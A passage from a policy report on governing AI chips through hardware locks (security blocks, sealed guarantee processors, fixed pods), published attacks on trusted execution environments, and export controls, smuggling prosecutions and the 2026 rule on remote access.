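The manufacturers' incentives probably explain more. Petrie hoped that they would adopt licensing because it might let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out, and the CNAS report called for the US government to promise such access in advance. But in August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected controls that could disable its chips remotely without the user's knowledge and consent, and declared that its products "do not and should not have kill switches". An openly announced licence is not secret and needs no remote signal, but the chips of a buyer in a dispute with the regulator would still stop working.

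Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated location checks as an optional software update. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported that Nvidia again denied that there was a kill switch when it introduced a service that lets data centres track their chips. Around the start of December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia said that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

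This is relevant to the retrofit problem because it suggests that a dominant supplier can impose new control software on at least some of its customers. But tracking demands much less than licensing, since a tracked chip keeps running wherever it is. The Chip Security Act also does not require licensing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it had not yet become law. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill, described in PC Gamer's 2025 article *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, came closer to licensing because it might have stopped diverted chips from starting up.

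## Limits built into silicon and sealed enclosures

A firmware licence depends on a few parts of a chip, such as secure boot and the meter, and an attacker who defeats one of them can run the chip without permission. Some researchers would rather build the limit into the chip's own circuits, or seal the chip in a case that destroys its keys when somebody opens it. Such designs could make each chip far more expensive to unlock. But they would take years to reach the market, and a mistake in the silicon would remain in every chip already sold.

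### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaced the single check in his firmware design with thousands of separate ones. Small circuits called security blocks would be scattered across the chip. Each does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out. The cycle works as follows:

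1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and does nothing useful.
2. Each block generates a random number. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner sends them to an authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
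5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops again.

Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which stops a machine when the operator lets go. A thief could block a remote "off" signal by shielding a stolen chip and disconnecting it from the internet, but the chip would still run out of licences.

As in the random-number version of Petrie's firmware design, a block does not have to record its old licences in scarce fuses, because an owner could reuse one only if the block happened to generate the same number again. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. Each licence's number has 128 bits, so the chance that a new number matches any of the earlier ones is about 1 in 10^25.

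A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, to check a signature. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

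Communication may be a bigger nuisance. At 16 bytes per number, a chip with 10,000 blocks has to send out 160 kilobytes for each renewal, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips has to send 1.6 gigabytes. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a design with closer to 1,000 blocks. Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, and their operators would worry that apparently random numbers could conceal stolen data.

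### What redundancy is worth

A defender of a computer system normally has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie's design aims to reverse this. Suppose an attack defeats each block with probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker has to defeat all n blocks. The chance of unlocking the chip is then p^n. For an attack that works 99 per cent of the time on a chip with 1,000 blocks,

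0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

The attacker would unlock about 4 chips in 100,000, even though the same technique would count as a complete success against a single lock. This result depends on its assumptions, and each row of the next table changes one of them while keeping the 1,000 blocks and the 99 per cent success rate.

| Assumption | Chance of unlocking a chip |
|---|---|
| One attempt per block, and every block must be defeated | About 4 in 100,000 |
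| The attacker can try twice on each block | About 90% |
| The chip still works with up to 20 blocks locked | Over 99% |
| There is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all the blocks together | About 5% |

A second attempt helps an attacker greatly, because an attack that fails once in a hundred tries fails twice in a row only once in ten thousand. Redundancy therefore works only if a failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off. Petrie suggests adding circuits that cancel a block's allowance when they detect interference, and placing the security transistors right next to the essential ones so that a slip of the editing tool ruins the chip.

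A less obvious problem is that a chip may still be usable when a few of its blocks stay locked. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that defeating most of them would be enough. Chipmakers routinely sell chips with some sections switched off. Nvidia's full design for the H100 has 144 processing units, for example, but the chips it sells use at most 132. If software can route work around a few locked blocks in the same way, an attacker doesn't need to defeat them all. To prevent this, designers would have to place the blocks where the whole chip depends on them, and Petrie wants auditors to check the layout for any path that avoids them.

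A shared flaw defeats the calculation altogether. If q is the chance that an attacker finds a weakness common to all the blocks, the chance of unlocking the chip becomes

q + (1 − q)p^n

If q is 5 per cent, the result is about 5 per cent whether the chip has 1,000 blocks or a million. The weakness might be a design error copied into every block, or a backdoor added at the factory. Stealing the authoriser's private key would have the same effect, as it would in the firmware design.

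Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in the same chip. Some would count licences in one-time fuses instead of relying on random numbers, which would need about 2,000 fuse bits for daily licences over five years. Others would use different cryptography, including methods meant to resist quantum computers. If an attacker had to break three designs, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be about 1 in 8,000. In practice the flaws would not be fully independent, because the same company would probably design all three kinds with the same tools and make them in the same factory.

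One variant uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, and a licence must contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about 2^25 guesses, or a year at one guess a second, but this assumes that the request stays the same while the attacker guesses. If every failed guess brings a new request, the attacker has a three-quarters chance of getting each bit right, because they know half the bits and have an even chance of guessing each of the others. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, that takes around six weeks on average, so the block would need a longer delay or more secret bits.

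The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend $100,000 on each chip, which is more than an H100 costs, so the per-chip cost c would have to exceed $100,000 to stop it. The time needed to unlock the chips may be a bigger obstacle. In an invented example, a circuit-editing machine needs ten minutes for each block. A chip with 1,000 blocks then takes about a week, and a hundred machines finish 10,000 chips in roughly two years. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they need nearly twenty years, by which time the chips are worthless. If each edit were 99 per cent reliable, the machines would also ruin almost every chip they worked on.

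### A guard processor in a sealed case

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the protection in one place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and applies rules to it, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference.

The version recommended for stronger guarantees gives the guarantee processor direct access to the chip's data path. The processor could replace the network controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. It would encrypt outgoing data so that outsiders could not read or alter it, count the chip's operations, and hold data back if a job broke a rule. A single chip cannot train a large model, so controlling its connections gives considerable control over its use.

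A FlexHEG could also support claims about what a developer has not done. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If verified records account for 98 per cent of them, the developer can have used no more than about 5 × 10^23 for anything else, which is about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The developer would not have to show the model to an inspector. An off-switch cannot support such claims, because it only controls whether the chip runs.

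An enclosure must be stronger to enforce rules about future use than to support claims about past use. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for claims about past use, as long as nobody could open large numbers of them without being discovered. Rules about future use require a tamper-responsive enclosure, so that the owner cannot open the case, remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. When this kind of enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the keys and permanently disables the chip, for instance by blowing fuses.

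For decades, banks have used sealed modules that erase their keys when tampered with, but a secure enclosure is not enough to protect the keys. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from a system based on IBM's 4758 without opening the module, which was certified to the highest American standard for physical security. They used a weakness in the commands its software accepted, and IBM later corrected the weakness with an update.

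AI chips are harder to seal than bank modules. An H100 can give off 700 watts of heat, and technicians need to replace parts. The enclosure must let coolant through but block tools, and vibration or maintenance must not set off its tamper alarm. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and each gave a false alarm once in a thousand years (invented figures), it would lose 100 working chips a year. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

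Ansari notes that giving one processor control makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The published designs also do not specify how much the chip would slow down when all its traffic passes through a second processor. A FlexHEG added to existing chips would be available sooner, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker could detach it more easily than one built into the chip. Ansari recommends using the counters already in chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

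### Fixed groups of chips

The RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp, who also worked on offline licensing, proposed a narrower limit called the "fixed set". As Ansari describes it, chips could exchange data at high speed only within a pod, a group of chips authorised in advance. Connections to chips outside the pod would be slow, so a buyer could run finished models or train small ones but could not combine thousands of chips for a very large training run.

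O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing this with encrypted connections, because chips without the right keys cannot join the group. The encryption would also protect a company's model from theft as it moved between chips. The H100 already has fast links suited to a pod, but no mechanism that slows its connections to chips outside one.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on data transfer outside the pod. Each of DeepSeek's H800s could send data between servers 50 times as fast. The scheduling methods that compensated for the H800's slower links would therefore not be enough, and developers would need methods that exchange data much less often.

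Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to a survey of decentralised training cited by Ansari. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ten billion parameters at two bytes each come to 20 gigabytes, which a link of 1 gigabyte a second carries in 20 seconds, adding less than 1 per cent to the training time. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 33 minutes for each exchange, nearly as long as the interval between exchanges, unless engineers compressed the data or used several links at once. The survey found it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

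Pod size is also difficult to choose. DeepSeek used groups of 144 chips to generate answers from a finished model, so a limit well below that would hamper ordinary commercial use. But a pod large enough for such work is also a fairly capable training machine, and slow links can join several of them. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training without hindering legitimate work. The fixed set may resist tampering well enough, but erosion could still make it useless.

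### Cheap attacks on protected servers

No outsider has tested these designs, because none of them exists as a product. The closest evidence comes from trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data secret even from the people who run the machine. Cloud companies use them to reassure customers, and many proposals for governing AI chips rely on the attestation reports that processors produce with this technology.

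In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the latest trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. The attack exposed cryptographic keys, including attestation keys that let an attacker undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips as well. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000.

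A month earlier, KU Leuven had announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with colleagues in Britain for less than €50. It extracted sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. The university warned that anyone with limited physical access, such as maintenance staff, could carry it out without leaving a trace. Some of the same researchers had defeated AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, using $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

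| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | $10 | Data in memory protected by AMD | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Data protected by Intel and AMD | Outside the protection they promise; Intel pointed to an extra safeguard on newer processors |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys | Outside the protection they promise; Intel later revoked a leaked key |

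Neither company disputed that the attacks worked. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD stated that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. It gave the same answer to what appears to be Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier statement, which had advised customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically.

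This advice is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud company, because the company has guards, locked doors and a reputation to lose. It does not help a regulator who suspects the owner of the machine, because the owner controls the building and can work on the server undisturbed. The case that the manufacturers exclude therefore matters most for enforcing a limit.

TEE.fail also exposed a mismatch in which physical attacks suppliers aim to stop. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including some attacks on a server's memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. But the chip's protected mode depends on a main processor from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude all physical attacks. TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's attestation through the main processor, without breaking into the AI chip.

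The low equipment prices can mislead because they leave out the researchers' expertise and time, which belong to the one-time cost F. The per-machine cost c depends on the attacker's goal. Reading the data on 10,000 servers would require interfering with each one, but an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a single machine can use it to forge any number of reports.

TEE.fail demonstrated this with an automated program that produced fake reports using a genuine Intel key. In November Intel added the key to its revocation lists, so anyone who checks reports against a current list should now reject the fakes. People with an old copy of the list will still accept them. Intel could revoke this key because the attack had been published, whereas a smuggler would keep the attack secret. A regulator might still catch the smuggler by noticing that hundreds of chips were reporting under one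 identity.

These results are strong evidence against plans to rely on the attestation in today's servers. They are less relevant to Petrie's security blocks, because the main version stores no secret that an attacker could extract. A FlexHEG does depend on secret keys, so its enclosure would have to protect every connection through which an attacker could reach them.

### Why a flaw in silicon stays there

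The manufacturer can rewrite the memory that holds firmware. A circuit is a physical pattern that a factory prints in layers on the silicon through a set of masks, so an update sent over the internet can't change it. To correct a circuit, the manufacturer has to change the design, make new masks and produce new chips, which typically takes months. Then somebody has to replace the old chips.

Firmware can sometimes work around a faulty circuit by switching it off. This does not help when the faulty circuit is the one that enforces the limit, because switching it off removes the limit and leaving it on keeps the flaw. Owners who benefit from the flaw will not return the chip for replacement either. Nintendo had this problem with the first Switch and could protect only the consoles it had not yet built.

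The attacks on servers followed a similar pattern. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software changes, but KU Leuven's researchers said that Battering RAM could not easily be fixed because it exploited the way the hardware encrypts memory. The additional safeguard that Intel recommended against such attacks is available only on its newer processors.

Petrie's public key raises the same problem. He wants it wired into the silicon so that nobody can change it, by accident or on purpose, but then nobody can replace it if a thief gets the matching private key. In his firmware design, an update could install a new public key, at least on chips whose owners cooperated. In the silicon version, every chip with the old key would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked. Petrie would limit the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key and by requiring several parties to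 sign each licence.

A flaw could also stop honest owners from using their chips, because if every block is essential, a single failed block disables the chip. At an invented failure rate of one in a million per block per year, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would break down each year because of their locks, or 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000. Designers could reduce this by letting a chip work with a few dead blocks, but that tolerance would also help an attacker. Petrie expects the testing methods that chipmakers use for other circuits to keep such failures under control.

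### How long the designs would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Hardware-enforced licensing was among those that "require R&D", which had no working prototype. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a working prototype, "near-term" ones need only engineering, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones. The table lists some of the 20.

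| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Cutting off a customer's access to cloud computing | Currently deployable |
| Limiting cluster size with equipment outside the chip | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip in a way the owner cannot alter | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Security blocks that switch off a chip | Requires R&D |
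| Limiting a chip's connections from within, as in the fixed set | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only when several parties have signed | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published research rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Manufacturers may have unpublished prototypes. Even so, the mechanisms that are ready mostly monitor owners or rely on administrative penalties, while those that would physically restrict a chip are still only proposals.

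Ansari takes the timetable from the CNAS report, which allowed 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG hardware built into AI chips. They allowed one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful for frontier development.

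The second period is fairly short because companies buy so many new chips, not because they throw the old ones away. Petrie cites a finding by the institute Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today will make up less than 4 per cent of the total in four years. But their owners will have as much computing power as before, and better algorithms will let them do more with it. The new hardware could restrict the largest future projects without affecting what somebody can do with a warehouse of old chips. If the growth in computing power slowed, the old chips would stay competitive for longer.

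Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that a manufacturer starting work on built-in hardware in April 2025, when they published, would need until at least the end of 2028. Only a version added to existing chips could have been ready by 2027, and it would have been less secure.

Ansari sees another deadline, because a government can require new hardware only while a few companies within its reach make almost all advanced chips. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and built-in limits give customers who object to them another reason to buy Chinese chips. Nobody knows how long chipmaking will stay concentrated, but the concentration is more likely to end before an eight-year plan is finished than before a two-year one.

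### The dispute over off-switches

Nvidia rejected kill switches in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared one to "buying a car where the dealership keeps a remote for your parking brake", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He argued that such features would be permanent flaws that hackers could exploit, and that requiring them could harm American security. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might avoid chips that another government could disable.

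On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, just over two weeks after the company had announced that it expected to resume selling the chip to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of a kill switch in the H20. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying it. A proposal for a kill switch had become a reason to distrust a chip that apparently did not have one, and Nvidia could not easily prove that its proprietary design did not contain one.

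Reber's objection has a well-known precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a court order obtain the key. The following year the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought products containing the chip, and the government abandoned the project. The example supports Nvidia's claim that built-in controls are hard to get right, although this flaw let users escape the control rather than let hackers in.

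An off-switch creates a target for sabotage. Petrie's design has no shutdown command for an attacker to send, but cutting off the supply of licences would have the same effect more slowly. An attacker might block communications with the authoriser, or destroy its keys and so disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. The longer licences would give engineers time to restore a connection or deliver new licences by hand, but they would also give a thief the same extra time to use stolen chips.

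The authoriser could also abuse its power. Ansari warns that established AI companies might influence the rules to exclude competitors, that authoritarian governments might misuse the controls, and that the United States could gain leverage over every country that imports its chips. The IAEA can inspect nuclear facilities with a state's consent but cannot switch them off remotely.

One response is to split the key among several parties, such as five governments. If a licence needs signatures from m of the n parties, a thief has to steal m keys, and blocking all licences requires n − m + 1 parties to refuse to sign.

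| Signatures required out of five | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block every licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures protects best against theft but lets any single government shut down everyone's chips. Requiring three of the five is a sensible compromise if the five governments do not belong to the same alliance. Choosing the five governments is a political problem that cryptography does not solve, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

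Open designs would partly address the suspicion that China voiced. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to examine the guarantee processor, and Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published security designs, as possible starting points. Auditors would also have to confirm that the factory followed the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. This should work best against a backdoor in the masks, because every chip made from them would contain it. However, a buyer who fears a kill switch also has to worry about the other 99.5 per cent of the chip, whose design Nvidia is unlikely to publish.

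A third reply is to give the hardware fewer functions. A chip that only records its use cannot shut down a hospital, and a tamper-evident case does not destroy anything when it raises a false alarm. Narrow functions are also easier to audit. But the researchers' own plans leave room for more functions. FlexHEG is designed so that its rules can change after the sale, and an update could even change who has to approve later updates. Petrie suggests that his security blocks might eventually permit only particular models or keep a log of the chip's work. A buyer who accepted a simple off-switch would have reason to ask what the next version would do.

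## Export conditions, end-use promises and location checks

Until someone builds an off-switch or a sealed enclosure for advanced AI chips, the United States has to rely on law and contract to keep them out of China. These limits bind the people who handle the chips without changing the chips themselves. A typical chip passes through several companies, each of which makes a different promise. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which mounts it in a server with seven others. A distributor in Singapore buys the server and sells it to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents it by the hour to customers it may never meet.

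### Licences and end-user statements

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Until November 2026, American rules required one for advanced chips going to about 40 countries. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that they also required one for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. The rules also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so they still apply after the first sale, unlike an ordinary contract, which binds only the people who signed it.

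The exporter relies heavily on what the buyer says to decide whether a sale needs a licence. In an end-user statement, the buyer states which company will use the chips, where, and for what purpose. A false statement could let a sale avoid licensing altogether, because chips going to a genuine Singaporean company did not need a licence. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a common method in which shell companies in countries outside the controls buy the chips and smugglers move them on. It cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

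American prosecutors described similar methods in several cases in 2025. In August they charged two people in California with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the complaint, one invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore, but an American export official there found no such company at the address and could not confirm that the chips had arrived. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four people who had allegedly bought chips through a company that had "Realtor" in its name but never dealt in property. The prosecutors said the group had shipped 400 A100s to China before investigators stopped two more deliveries.

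In a third case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said members of the wider network told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company, and the shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the supplier may never have to ask the government about the buyer.

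These methods cost little for each chip. One false statement can cover a thousand chips as easily as ten, so in the formula C(N) = F + cN the per-chip cost c is mostly freight and middlemen's fees. A promise therefore has to deter people through the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a smuggler gains G if a shipment gets through and loses L if caught, which happens with probability p. Smuggling does not pay if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or

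p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a smuggler stands to gain $10 million and lose $100 million (both figures are invented), a 9 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter them. But a shell company with no assets might lose only $1 million, so the chance would have to exceed 91 per cent. Prison raises the loss considerably for people within reach of American courts (the maximum is 20 years), but not for a buyer who stays in China.

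### Resale bans and inspections

A manufacturer can forbid its customers to resell chips without permission and punish those who do by withholding new chips, repairs or software support. When senators complained about smuggling in March 2026, Nvidia replied that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. This makes a smuggled chip less valuable, but Reuters found in 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing Nvidia chips that the company could not legally have sold in China. Nvidia also has no contract with a chip's third or fourth owner and may not be able to identify them.

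Inspectors can check whether the buyer still has the chips. The American government has very few people to do this abroad, and in early 2025 it reportedly had only one export control officer for all of South-East Asia, so manufacturers and server makers do some checks themselves.

The most serious known allegation of a faked inspection concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including one of its founders, but not the company itself. They alleged that the defendants arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent many of them to China. They also alleged that the group displayed non-working replicas to satisfy auditors, and that someone used a hair dryer to loosen labels on real servers and move them to the replicas.

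If this is true, the inspections failed because the auditors checked labels. The sampling formula given earlier in this report works only if inspectors can recognise a missing chip when they examine it, so a larger sample doesn't help against good dummies. Inspectors could have switched the servers on and requested a signed attestation from each chip, which a dummy could not have produced. The allegation is therefore a stronger argument for adding electronic checks to inspections than for sending more inspectors.

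### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed International, a large Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips, shows how hard it is to establish what happened to chips after a sale. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Infobae, citing NBC News, describes the American inquiry as criminal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls and will cooperate with the authorities. It does not appear to have been publicly charged by early December 2026.

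Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". A complete count would be good evidence that the chips were all still in place that day, and stronger evidence if Nvidia said whether its staff had read labels or queried running chips. But a count does not establish who was using the chips. Until November 2026, Megaspeed could have kept all the chips in an authorised data centre and rented them to Chinese customers without exporting anything to China.

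The investigation has also affected the politics of export controls. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said the controversy had increased his colleagues' support for the bill.

### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The most widely cited estimate, from CNAS (2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The width of that range matters because the chips could amount to anything from one large cluster to a national programme.

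The other available figures measure different things, so they can't be added together.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Estimated smuggling to China in 2024 |
| *Financial Times* | At least $1 billion | Nvidia chips reaching China in three months of 2025 |
| Super Micro indictment | About $2.5 billion | Alleged server sales to one intermediary, not all proved to have reached China |
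| Texas case | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 |
| C4ADS | $13.4 million | Restricted Nvidia chips identified on regional trade routes, 2022–2025 |

At an assumed $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion, more than 300 times the value C4ADS traced through trade records. Some of that gap could be error in the CNAS estimate, but most of it is to be expected because smugglers falsify trade records. A low confirmed total therefore does not mean that the true total is low.

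Nvidia disagrees. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Huang said in 2025 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s. By October 2026 the company was arguing instead that the diversion known to authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's account of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

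This second argument is stronger, because the controls are meant to limit China's total capacity, and a few thousand chips hardly change it. But it applies only to known diversion, and the alleged Super Micro sales would already be hard to dismiss as too small to matter. The argument also depends on where the chips go. Ten buyers with a thousand chips each can't do very much individually, but the same 10,000 chips in one laboratory would be enough for a very large training run.

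### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without owning the chips or having them in China. It can send its data to a rented cluster in Malaysia and download the finished model. This is circumvention without smuggling, in the strict sense used in this report. Before November 2026 it might not have broken any export term, because the chips stayed where the licence or the rules allowed them to be.

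Chinese companies made considerable use of this option. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

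The US government had tried to discourage the practice through customer checks. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag. This meant suppliers should consider whether a military-intelligence or weapons use was possible. But a red flag is only a reason to ask questions, so a cloud company that received a plausible answer about shopping recommendations or video could usually continue.

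BIS replaced much of this with a firm rule on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones that share work. The rule also applies to chips already installed, so an operator needs authorisation if its data centre starts renting capacity above the threshold to such a company.

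TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate that puts the threshold at about 750 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips running continuously would take about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. At 40 per cent of that speed, which is more realistic, they would take just over a year. A customer with fewer than 750 chips can do useful work, but would find it hard to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

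Some overseas use therefore still complies with the export terms. Companies can rent less than the threshold, and the rule excludes certain commercial recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. Operators already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. If it combined them for a single job, they would probably count as linked, but the operators could notice only if they knew about one another.

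The rule relies on operators and suppliers to find out who their customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it reaches beyond the direct customer to anyone training or providing models on behalf of a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under the export rules generally includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. It may still be deceived when it does ask, because a Singapore company with local directors and concealed Chinese owners can pass a customer check just as it can complete an end-user statement.

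### What contracts do better

Despite these failures, legal conditions can take effect faster than new chip designs and can cover chips already in use. BIS released the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, whereas Ansari's timetable for new security hardware is five and a half to eight years. The rule also applied to chips that had been in data centres for years, without requiring their owners to install anything.

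Contracts and regulations can also cover facts that a chip cannot detect. A processor can count its operations and, with help, establish roughly where it is, but it cannot detect that the company renting it belongs to a group in Beijing or that the resulting model is for a military customer. A lawyer with access to ownership records can sometimes find out. Similarly, it would be very difficult to build a chip that recognised a commercial recommender system qualifying for an exclusion, but under the November rule operators only have to claim the exclusion in a filing with BIS.

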